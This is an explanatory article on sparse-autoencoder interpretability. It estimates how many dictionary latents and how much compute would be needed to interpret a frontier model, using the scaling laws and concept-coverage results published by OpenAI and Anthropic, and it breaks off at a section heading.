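# How many latents and how much compute would it take to interpret a frontier model with sparse dictionaries?

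## Sparse dictionaries and the question of their size

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. One of its tools, the sparse dictionary, splits a language model's internal activity into many separate units, in the hope that people can name each one. The dictionary is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network trained on the activity of the language model under study, called the subject model. In 2024 OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million units and Anthropic trained one of 34 million, each on its own commercial model. Both companies concluded that a complete dictionary would probably have to be far larger. How much larger depends on how these dictionaries work and on what "complete" means.

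### Activations, concepts and superposition

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, so an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers learn little by reading the entries one at a time, because single neurons in large language models rarely track one clean property of the text, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

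Their alternative treats each concept as a direction in the space. A concept (many papers say "feature") here means anything the subject model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. An activation is then a sum, x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where w₁ is the direction of the first concept and a₁ is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

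This picture is probably incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all of them are, and cites work showing that the strong claim is false for some models. A concept may also vary along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gives the example of a model that places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would make it natural to treat the days of the week as one continuous concept.

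A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, yet a language model with a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI safety* that if two neighbouring concepts in the pentagon are both present at strength 1, reading one of them back gives 1.31 instead of 1.

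Interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once, and a large space can hold a huge number of concepts because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with its dimension d. Levine also gives the classical result that, if there are m concepts and at most s are active together, randomly chosen directions allow exact recovery of the mixture once d exceeds roughly a constant times s·log(m/s). With 100 concepts active, going from a billion concepts to a trillion raises the required d by only about 43%. The geometry therefore gives no useful upper limit on the number of concepts, so researchers have to estimate it from data.

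### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its units are called latents, and each has its own direction in activation space, which may or may not match a concept. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on the GPT-4 dictionary, set out the standard version. In slightly simplified notation:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)
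- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c
- Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the values in z)

The encoder subtracts a learned offset c from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix E with one row per latent. This gives each latent a score, which is high when the activation points along that latent's row. The encoder then adds a learned bias b, and a ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds everything up to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. Training, which uses no concept labels, adjusts the matrices so that x̂ comes close to x while the penalty λ keeps most latents at zero.

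As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every active score toward zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this with TopK, a rule that keeps the k highest scores, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. It also lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly.

In the pentagon example, suppose concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so the activation is (1.31, 0.95), and an SAE has five latents aligned exactly with the five concepts. The raw scores are 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62 and −0.50. A bias of −0.31 on every latent turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 after the ReLU, and the decoder reconstructs the activation perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the training loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. On a token where concept 1 appears alone, however, the same bias makes the reconstruction worse by lowering the concept's score from 1 to 0.69, so the trained bias has to be a compromise between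 the two cases.

If we remove the latent for concept 2, the SAE reconstructs only concept 1, and the squared error is 1 out of a total squared length of 2.62. Removing the latent adds no error on a token where concept 1 appears alone. The average error that a missing latent adds therefore depends on how often its concept appears in text.

### Measuring a dictionary

The width of a dictionary, n, is its total number of latents. Its sparsity, written k or L0, is the number active on one token. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

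A dictionary's width can overstate how many working latents it has, because some latents die. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the "34 million" dictionary with only about 12 million live latents. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary, partly by adding a loss term that revives dead latents.

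Reconstruction error is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. In the example with the missing latent, the error is 0.38 on that token if the average activation is zero. The Anthropic dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so their error was 0.35 or less.

Downstream loss is a more practical measure. Researchers replace the subject model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where 0% corresponds to zeroing the layer's activations. Zeroing them does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the compute needed to train a language model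 to the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 running through the same dictionary was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Low error is also not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible one, but would explain nothing.

### Power laws and the risk of extending them

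As dictionaries get wider, their error tends to fall along a curve of the form L(n) = A·n^(−a) + B, where n is the number of latents. The first term is the error that more latents can remove. A sets its size, and the width exponent, a, sets how fast it falls. B is the floor, the error that remains at any width. Halving the removable error takes 16 times as many latents if a is 0.25, and 1,024 times as many if a is 0.1.

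Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start from a simple model that might explain the curve's shape, in which every concept is a single direction and needs exactly one latent. The best dictionary of width n then covers the n most common concepts. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss from the uncovered concepts falls as n^(−α), so the exponent reflects how quickly concepts get rarer. The loss in this model approaches zero as the dictionary grows, but Gao and colleagues found that their fits improved substantially when they included a floor above zero. They had not been sure that there should be a floor, and suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might account for it.

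The floor is where forecasts are most fragile. Suppose a researcher measures an error of 0.40 with 100,000 latents and 0.30 with a million. These invented numbers fit two quite different laws:

| Width | No floor (a = 0.125) | Floor of 0.20 (a = 0.30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 316,000 | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| 1 million | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 billion | 0.127 | 0.213 |

Between the two measurements, the laws differ by at most about 0.005, which ordinary noise between training runs could hide. But reaching an error of 0.15 would take about 260 million latents under the law without a floor, and would be impossible with any number of latents under the law with one.

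Work on scaling laws for language models and other networks supports this. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, as it does in the table. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of small training runs. The fits agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely, and they consider such estimates unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. Uncertainty about the exponent also affects the forecast, and according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), this effect grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. A forecast from 16 million latents has to extend by a factor of about 60 to reach a billion and about 60,000 to reach a trillion.

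A scaling curve can also bend beyond the range that has been measured. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the curve for four-digit addition changed to a steeper power law at a training-set size of around 415, and the fits predicted the rest of the curve only when they included points at 720 or above. A sufficiently sharp break limits how well earlier points can predict what follows, however many training runs are available.

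### What the companies claimed in 2024

Two statements, made about two weeks apart in 2024, raised the question of size. The first came on May 21, when Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had found nowhere near all the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They expected that getting every concept in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and said the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said finding a full set would be "cost-prohibitive" with its techniques at the time.

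According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 6, 2024), fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features". This hedged remark appears in a list of limitations, covers a thousandfold range, and has no calculation behind it. It concerns a different issue from the tenfold loss of compute, but it comes directly after that finding, and a reader could easily take the larger number of features as the remedy for the loss.

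### Three targets

A dictionary can be built for any of three goals. The first is to capture most of the subject model's loss, so that the model predicts nearly as well with reconstructions as with its own activations. The second is to give most concepts their own latent. The third is to have the right latent available most of the time a concept occurs in text. The second and third goals both concern coverage, but the second counts concepts and the third counts occurrences, and the gap between the two measures can be huge.

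Suppose a model has a billion concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the millionth most common concept appears a tenth as often as the hundred-thousandth. A dictionary with latents for the million most common concepts would cover 0.1% of concepts and about 68% of occurrences. Covering 90% of occurrences would take roughly 120 million latents, and covering 90% of concepts would take 900 million. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation of their own results. Olah suspects that very rare concepts may be the vast majority in real models, though less important because they seldom come up.

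In the simplest model, loss follows occurrences because each missed occurrence adds the same amount to the loss. In practice, it may not track either kind of coverage. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single concept by their definition. Extra latents kept lowering the loss by dividing the circle into finer pieces, while the number of concepts covered stayed at one. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, so a reconstruction can also include a concept that has no latent of its own.

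The 2024 claims were about all the concepts, the most demanding of these targets and the one that matters to anyone hoping to make models safer by listing everything they represent. The tenfold compute figure was about loss, so we can't derive a number of concepts from it.

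## Loss curves fitted on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

OpenAI and Anthropic both fitted scaling curves to their dictionaries in 2024. Anthropic published the shape of its curve but not the numbers, so outside forecasters have to start from the formula that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted on one layer of GPT-4.

### How OpenAI fitted its curves

Gao and colleagues took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many concepts, but not so late that it had specialised in predicting the next token. They ran text through the model in 64-token stretches, scaled every activation vector to the same length, and trained TopK dictionaries of many widths to reconstruct the activations.

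Gao and colleagues used two rules for how long to train. Under the first, they looked for the lowest error achievable with a fixed compute budget and fitted the curve L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), where C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The smallest dictionaries did not fit the trend. They call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Minimizing loss for a given amount of compute is sensible for a language model, because people use its predictions. But people use a dictionary for its latents, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily whether or not its latents are any better.

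Under the second rule, they trained each dictionary until its error stopped falling, whatever that cost. The result is the best reconstruction that their method can achieve at a given width. From this series they fitted a joint law in width and sparsity:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ·log k + βₙ·log n + γ·log k·log n) + exp(ζ + η·log k)

The first term is the removable error and the second is the floor. The logarithms are natural ones.

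| Coefficient | Value | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | −0.50 | Overall size of the removable error |
| βₖ | 0.26 | How that size changes with k |
| βₙ | −0.017 | The part of the width exponent that does not depend on k |
| γ | −0.042 | How the width exponent changes with k |
| ζ | −1.32 | Overall size of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | How the floor changes with k |

For a fixed k, this reduces to A·n^(−a) + B, with a = 0.017 + 0.042·log k. The curve is 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.199 for 32 active latents and 2.14·n^(−0.221) + 0.177 for 128. Extra width therefore helps more when more latents are active, and the floor B is also slightly lower.

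### A billion latents and a trillion

The table extends the law to three widths, starting with that of OpenAI's largest dictionary (16.8 million latents, or 2^24). The figures are calculated from the published coefficients and are not results that OpenAI reported.

| Latents | Removable error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Removable error, k = 128 | Total error, k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
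| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.199 |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.216 | 0.005 | 0.182 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.177 |

At k = 32, two-thirds of the error at 16.8 million latents is a floor that adding latents can't lower. Making the dictionary 60 times wider lowers the total error by about 16%, and making it 60,000 times wider lowers it by about 28%. Each halving of the error above that floor takes about 71 times as many latents, though rounding in the published coefficients alone means this factor could be anywhere between 67 and 75. At k = 128, each halving takes about 23 times as many.

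Lowering the error by increasing the number of active latents takes less compute than doing so by adding latents. At 16.8 million latents, going from 32 active latents to 128 cuts the error by 0.068, while going to a billion latents with 32 active cuts it by 0.049. A billion latents with 128 active would match the lowest error that 32 active latents could reach with any number of latents.

Gao and colleagues limit the law to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active latents, approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 768 dimensions, many of their trends bent at k = 512, where the dictionaries had many latents active much of the time. A larger k also gives a person more latents to read on every token, which partly defeats the purpose of using a sparse dictionary.

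All of these figures lie well outside the data. In the plot of the joint fit, the width axis is marked only at 10,000 and 100,000 latents, so the widest dictionary in the fit probably had fewer than a million. The fit does not include the 16-million-latent dictionary, which had not converged when Gao and colleagues ran out of compute. They could only show its best checkpoint alongside the others. So the first row of the table extrapolates by a factor of at least 17, and the trillion-latent row by a factor of at least a million.

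### The same forecast without a floor

A fair way to test the effect of the floor is to draw a pure power law, which has no floor, through the joint law's errors at 10,000 and 100,000 latents. Deleting the floor from the formula would be less fair, because the remaining term would no longer match the errors at the widths that OpenAI measured. At k = 32 the two errors are 0.533 and 0.429, and the power law through them has an exponent of 0.095. At k = 128 the exponent is 0.122.

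| Latents | k = 32, with floor | k = 32, no floor | k = 128, with floor | k = 128, no floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.231 | 0.185 |
| 1 billion | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.113 |
| 1 trillion | 0.216 | 0.093 | 0.182 | 0.049 |

The versions with and without a floor differ modestly at 16.8 million latents and by more than a factor of two at a trillion. Reaching an error of 0.15 at k = 32 would take about 6.6 billion latents without the floor, but no number of latents would be enough with it.

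The evidence favours the version with a floor, which fitted OpenAI's data substantially better. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a paper on how the law varies between layers, adds that the version without a floor is a good approximation only where the floor is small compared with the removable error. For GPT-4 at k = 32, the floor and the removable error are already close at 100,000 latents (0.20 and 0.23).

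The height of the floor is much less certain. OpenAI's compute curve levels off at 0.09, while its joint law has a floor of 0.157 even at k = 512, the largest value in the fit. For a dictionary trained with GPT-4's entire pretraining compute, the compute curve predicts an error of 0.146, which is below the joint law's floor for every k up to 512. A dictionary trained with limited compute can't have a lower error than an unlimited one of the same sparsity, so at least one of the curves must fail before that point, unless the compute series used far more active latents than the joint fit did. I would treat 0.199 as one plausible value for the floor and would not be surprised if the true value were half that.

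### The curve for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries only at given compute budgets. They trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer over a grid of widths and numbers of training steps, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. A run's compute is proportional to its width times its number of steps, so they could find the width and number of steps that gave the lowest loss for each budget. This lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, although they warn that this may change at larger budgets.

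Anthropic used the Sonnet curve to decide how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary. The curve is of little use for forecasting, because Anthropic gave no exponent and, for safety and competitive reasons, left the units off some plots and withheld Sonnet's size. Readers can see that more compute kept lowering the loss over the range tested, but they can't work out how much further ten times more compute would lower it.

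Even if the Sonnet curve had units, it would be hard to compare with OpenAI's. The Sonnet loss is the squared error plus five times the penalty on active latents, so a lower value can come from better reconstruction or from weaker and fewer activations. In April 2024 Anthropic described cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed both parts of the loss by less than 1%, while the number of active latents fell by 30%. OpenAI's joint law avoids this problem by holding k fixed. The Sonnet curve also includes dead latents in the width.

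### What the remaining error costs GPT-4

An error of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how it affects the subject model. Gao and colleagues give two seemingly contradictory figures for their 16-million-latent dictionary. It recovers 98.2% of the loss, but it leaves GPT-4 performing like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

In a hypothetical example, the loss is 2.00 for the intact model, 2.18 with the dictionary's reconstructions and 12.00 with the layer's activations set to zero. The dictionary recovers 9.82 of the 10.00 points of loss that zeroing the activations adds, or 98.2%. If zeroing them had raised the loss to 22.00, the same dictionary would have scored 99.1%.

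The compute measure compares the dictionary with working language models. Their loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the invented example, if training with a tenth of the compute also raises the loss by 0.18, using the dictionary cancels the whole improvement from the last tenfold increase in compute. Both figures are correct, but the compute figure is much more informative for anyone who wants the interpreted model to be as capable as the original.

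We can roughly estimate how many latents it would take to recover that performance. Gao and colleagues found that, with k fixed, the added prediction loss follows a power law in the reconstruction error as the number of latents changes. The relationship was clean for GPT-2 small. The GPT-4 runs looked consistent with it, though they were less confident about those. Our estimate assumes that the added loss is proportional either to the error or to its square, and that each tenfold cut in training compute raises a model's loss by the same amount. The next table starts from the measured 10% and uses the errors for k = 32.

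| Latents | Equivalent share of GPT-4's compute, with floor | Without floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16.8 million | 10% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 15–20% | 21–35% |
| 1 trillion | 19–30% | 44–75% |
| No limit | 22–36% | 100% |

These numbers depend on several assumptions, including that the 16-million-latent dictionary lies on the k = 32 curve, which is doubtful because the dictionary was not fully trained. Still, the pattern is fairly robust. A billion latents would leave most of the compute-equivalent gap open in either case. A trillion might close much of it, but only if the floor is absent or far lower than the joint law suggests.

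The calculation also covers only one layer. Gao and colleagues got their figure by replacing GPT-4's activations at a single point and running every other layer normally.

### Fits on other models

Smaller studies allow a partial check on the GPT-4 exponents. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract. The dictionaries had between 16 and 128 active latents (k) and widths from about 3,000 to 14,000. The error fell as a power of the width, with an exponent that rose from 0.12 to 0.18 as k increased.

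These exponents are lower than GPT-4's 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.221 at k = 128 because O'Neill and colleagues fitted no floor, and leaving one out lowers the exponent. Fitting the GPT-4 law's total error in the same way, over the same widths and sparsities, gives exponents of about 0.09 to 0.14. Text embeddings therefore seem somewhat easier to reconstruct than GPT-4's activations, which is plausible for a narrow collection of scientific abstracts. A more useful result is that, in both cases, extra width helps more when more latents are active. The embedding study provides little evidence about a floor because its widest dictionary was less than five times the width of its narrowest.

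A later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), extends OpenAI's formula to dictionaries in which only the first g latents are available. It fits the formula to widths of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000, with an R² of 0.978. Setting g equal to the full width recovers an ordinary width law, and at k = 32 its exponent is about 0.007, practically zero. However, the coefficients are published to only two decimal places, so the unrounded values could give an exponent of about 0.05 or an error that rises slightly with width. The floor at k = 32 is 0.076, well under half of GPT-4's. Although the formula closely fits this fourfold range of widths, it can't reliably predict the error at a billion latents.

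The size of the subject model also matters. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but used less compute, down to about a millionth of GPT-4's. With k held at 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and had worse width exponents. For GPT-2 small, which is not in that series, they report an exponent of about 0.26. At that rate, halving the removable error takes about 14 times as many latents, compared with 71 times for GPT-4.

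Anthropic's early tests also suggest that error at a given dictionary size is higher for larger subject models. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with about 33 active per token, on a four-layer transformer and got an error of 0.16. The GPT-4 law gives 0.42 for nearly the same width and sparsity. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different kinds of dictionary and scaled the activations differently, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the subject models. Frontier models larger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would presumably need more latents than the tables above suggest, though no published curve shows how many more.

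### Other layers, longer texts and interpretability

The joint law describes one layer, and *The Geometric Wall* studies the variation between layers. There is good reason to expect such variation, because when Gao and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction error grew with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. The damage to the model's predictions followed a different pattern and was especially severe at the end of the network. A law fitted to the error at one depth may therefore predict the error at other depths poorly, and the lost performance even less well.

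Another limitation is that Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, which they say may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, which they attribute to the activations carrying more concepts by that point. People routinely give language models texts hundreds of times longer than these passages, so if the trend continues, the errors in the tables are lower than they would be in ordinary use.

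The law also depends on the training method. At k = 128, TopK dictionaries had a steeper width curve than ones with the older ReLU design, so the exponent depends partly on the dictionary as well as on GPT-4. Better methods could improve on all the forecasts here, but a fit to existing dictionaries can't be used to predict by how much.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without making them understandable. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by automatically writing a rule for each latent, based on simple patterns of tokens. They then ran the model with each latent's real value replaced by the rule's prediction. At best, the model did better than a weak baseline that predicts each token from the previous token alone, and the rules failed to explain most of what the dictionary had reconstructed. Explanations that capture more than simple patterns would surely do better.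 But Gao and colleagues also found that a large share of randomly chosen activations in GPT-4 did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

Wider dictionaries generally scored better on their interpretability tests, so the loss curves are relevant to interpretability. Activating more latents lowered the error and helped on some other tests, but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. Under the joint law, the least compute-intensive way to lower the error may therefore make a dictionary harder to read. Templeton and colleagues similarly could study quite precisely how to lower the loss, but had no principled way to choose between accuracy and sparsity, or to tell whether they had chosen well.

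## Counts of the concepts that dictionaries find

To gauge how many concepts a dictionary has found, which a loss curve can't show, researchers can list things that the subject model has clearly learned about and check how many of them have a latent. Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the result is the best available evidence that a complete dictionary would need billions of latents.

### How Anthropic checked for a concept

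Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. They then asked Claude 3 Sonnet to explain what each of the five most active latents responds to. A human rater decided whether any explanation gave the concept, or some part of it, as the latent's main subject. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, while one with the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" only just did.

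The clearest gap was in London. Sonnet could list all 32 of the city's boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their 34-million-latent dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 were missing. Some of these may have had a latent that wasn't among the five most active. The dictionary covers only the middle layer, so Sonnet may also compute some of this knowledge in other layers.

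The check can also be too generous. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. According to the post, the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations were less specific, and often concerned other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. But the strong activations, which have the most effect on the model's behaviour, matched the label well. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent activates when its concept appears. Their count therefore measures coverage per concept, and it could be high even if many latents miss a large share of their concept's occurrences.

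### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues repeated the check on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionary's training data. This method has some errors because, for example, a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

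Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents.

| Dictionary | Alive latents | Even chance at slightly less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million latents | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million latents | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
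| 34 million latents | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The threshold was similar across the four categories. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They concluded that finding a concept seen once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

A dictionary with a billion alive latents would need a larger total width, because some latents die. The width would have to be almost 2.9 billion if 65% of the latents died, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, but less than 1.1 billion with the 7% that OpenAI achieved. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of concepts learned. If it needed 1,000 examples, learning a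 concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens.

The rule is simple and fits well, but it comes from three dictionaries with between 1 million and 12 million alive latents, and a billion latents is about 80 times the size of the largest. The tested concepts are also all things with one-word names. Concepts such as sarcasm or an intention to deceive, which have no single word to search for, may follow a different rule.

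Another open question is whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in Sonnet's is the one that matters. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell, because Anthropic trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's training data. If the dictionary's data matters, researchers looking for a particular rare concept could find it with a much smaller dictionary trained on text where that concept is common.

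### An illustration with Zipf's law

The frequency rule gives the number of latents needed to reach a concept of a given rarity, but not the number of concepts. To get that number, we have to assume how quickly concepts get rarer. The following example again uses Zipf's law and is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

Suppose Sonnet has a billion concepts, and the 12 million alive latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary cover the 12 million most common. Under Zipf's law, the total frequency of the first n concepts is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about ln(n) + 0.58. This is 16.9 for 12 million concepts and 21.3 for a billion. The dictionary would cover 1.2% of the concepts but 16.9/21.3, or about 79%, of their occurrences. With a trillion concepts, it would cover 0.0012% of them and about 60% of occurrences.

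Even at 79% coverage, almost every token would involve concepts that have no latent. According to the frequency rule, the 12-millionth concept appears about once in 12 million tokens. Under Zipf's law, the most common concept must then be present on nearly every token, and the sums above give the average number of concepts per token. That average would be about 21, of which four would have no latent. With a trillion concepts, it would be 28, of which 11 would have no latent.

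The result depends heavily on the exponent in Zipf's law. The next table shows the share of occurrences that 12 million latents would cover if frequencies fell slightly more slowly or quickly.

| Relative frequency of the nth concept | One billion concepts | One trillion concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n^0.9 | 59% | 28% |
| 1/n | 79% | 60% |
| 1/n^1.1 | 92% | 87% |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.9 reduces coverage about as much as increasing the number of concepts a thousandfold. Since the exponent is unknown, coverage anywhere from a third to nine-tenths is a reasonable guess for a dictionary of this size.

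The example also assumes that every alive latent covers a different concept. If just one in ten did, the dictionary would cover 1.2 million concepts, and the share of a billion concepts' occurrences that it covers would fall only from 79% to 68%.

### Rare concepts and combinations of latents

Counting occurrences treats them all as equally important, which is a poor assumption for safety work. Many broad concepts that matter for safety are common enough to have latents already. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, backdoors in code and biological weapons. Specific versions of these concepts, such as a particular laboratory technique or the phrase that triggers a particular backdoor, are rarer. A concept that appears once in ten billion tokens would probably have no latent in a dictionary with a billion alive latents, but it would still appear about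 100 times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens a day.

However, a concept without its own latent may still be represented by several latents together, as in the earlier example of New York City. A dictionary with 1,000 latents for places and 1,000 for occupations can represent a million combinations, such as "Belgian dentist", without a latent for each. Some of the missing London boroughs may be represented this way.

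Combinations of latents help more with reconstruction than with finding concepts. Someone who wants to know whether the model is representing Belgian dentists can check whether the two latents are both active, but only if they already know to look for that concept and which latents to combine. A list of the 2,000 latents wouldn't show which of the million combinations the model represents as distinct concepts.

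### Splitting and the choice of units

Feature splitting is one reason to doubt our assumption so far that there is a definite number of concepts to find. It occurs when a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It isn't obvious whether those eleven latents represent eleven concepts or parts of one.

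Wider dictionaries do find some new concepts. Anthropic's two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby match in the smallest. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish such additions from splitting, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, and it had to replace an old latent instead.

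Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger dictionary's latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller one. On GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error when added. By adding these and then swapping the rest in groups, they went from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and the error fell on average at each stage. The extra latents therefore contain both new information and new versions of old information.

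Some of the new versions were combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each pair, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training favours the larger set because it is sparser, although it adds no information. With three properties of 100 values each, a dictionary needs 300 latents to represent the values separately and a million to represent every combination.

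Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second dictionary on the latent directions of the first. The second dictionary split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that latents are often not the smallest units, that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce one correct set of latents, and that researchers should choose the width that suits their task.

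One could reply that a second dictionary would find shared parts even if the language model also uses "Einstein" as a single unit, because latents with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a correct set of units exists. But their results do mean that billions of latents would not amount to billions of concepts, since some of the latents would probably be combinations of concepts that a smaller dictionary already has.

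Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs.

Zipf's law could partly reconcile this with a fixed list of concepts. Under that law, 90% of the n most common concepts are less than ten times as common as the nth. Most latents in any dictionary would therefore be for concepts fairly close to the threshold, where chance could decide which ones a given run finds. Two runs could then differ a lot even if all their latents matched real concepts. If this explanation is right, the latents that two runs share should mostly be for common concepts. It can't explain why two runs would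 divide the same common concept in different ways.

### Absorption

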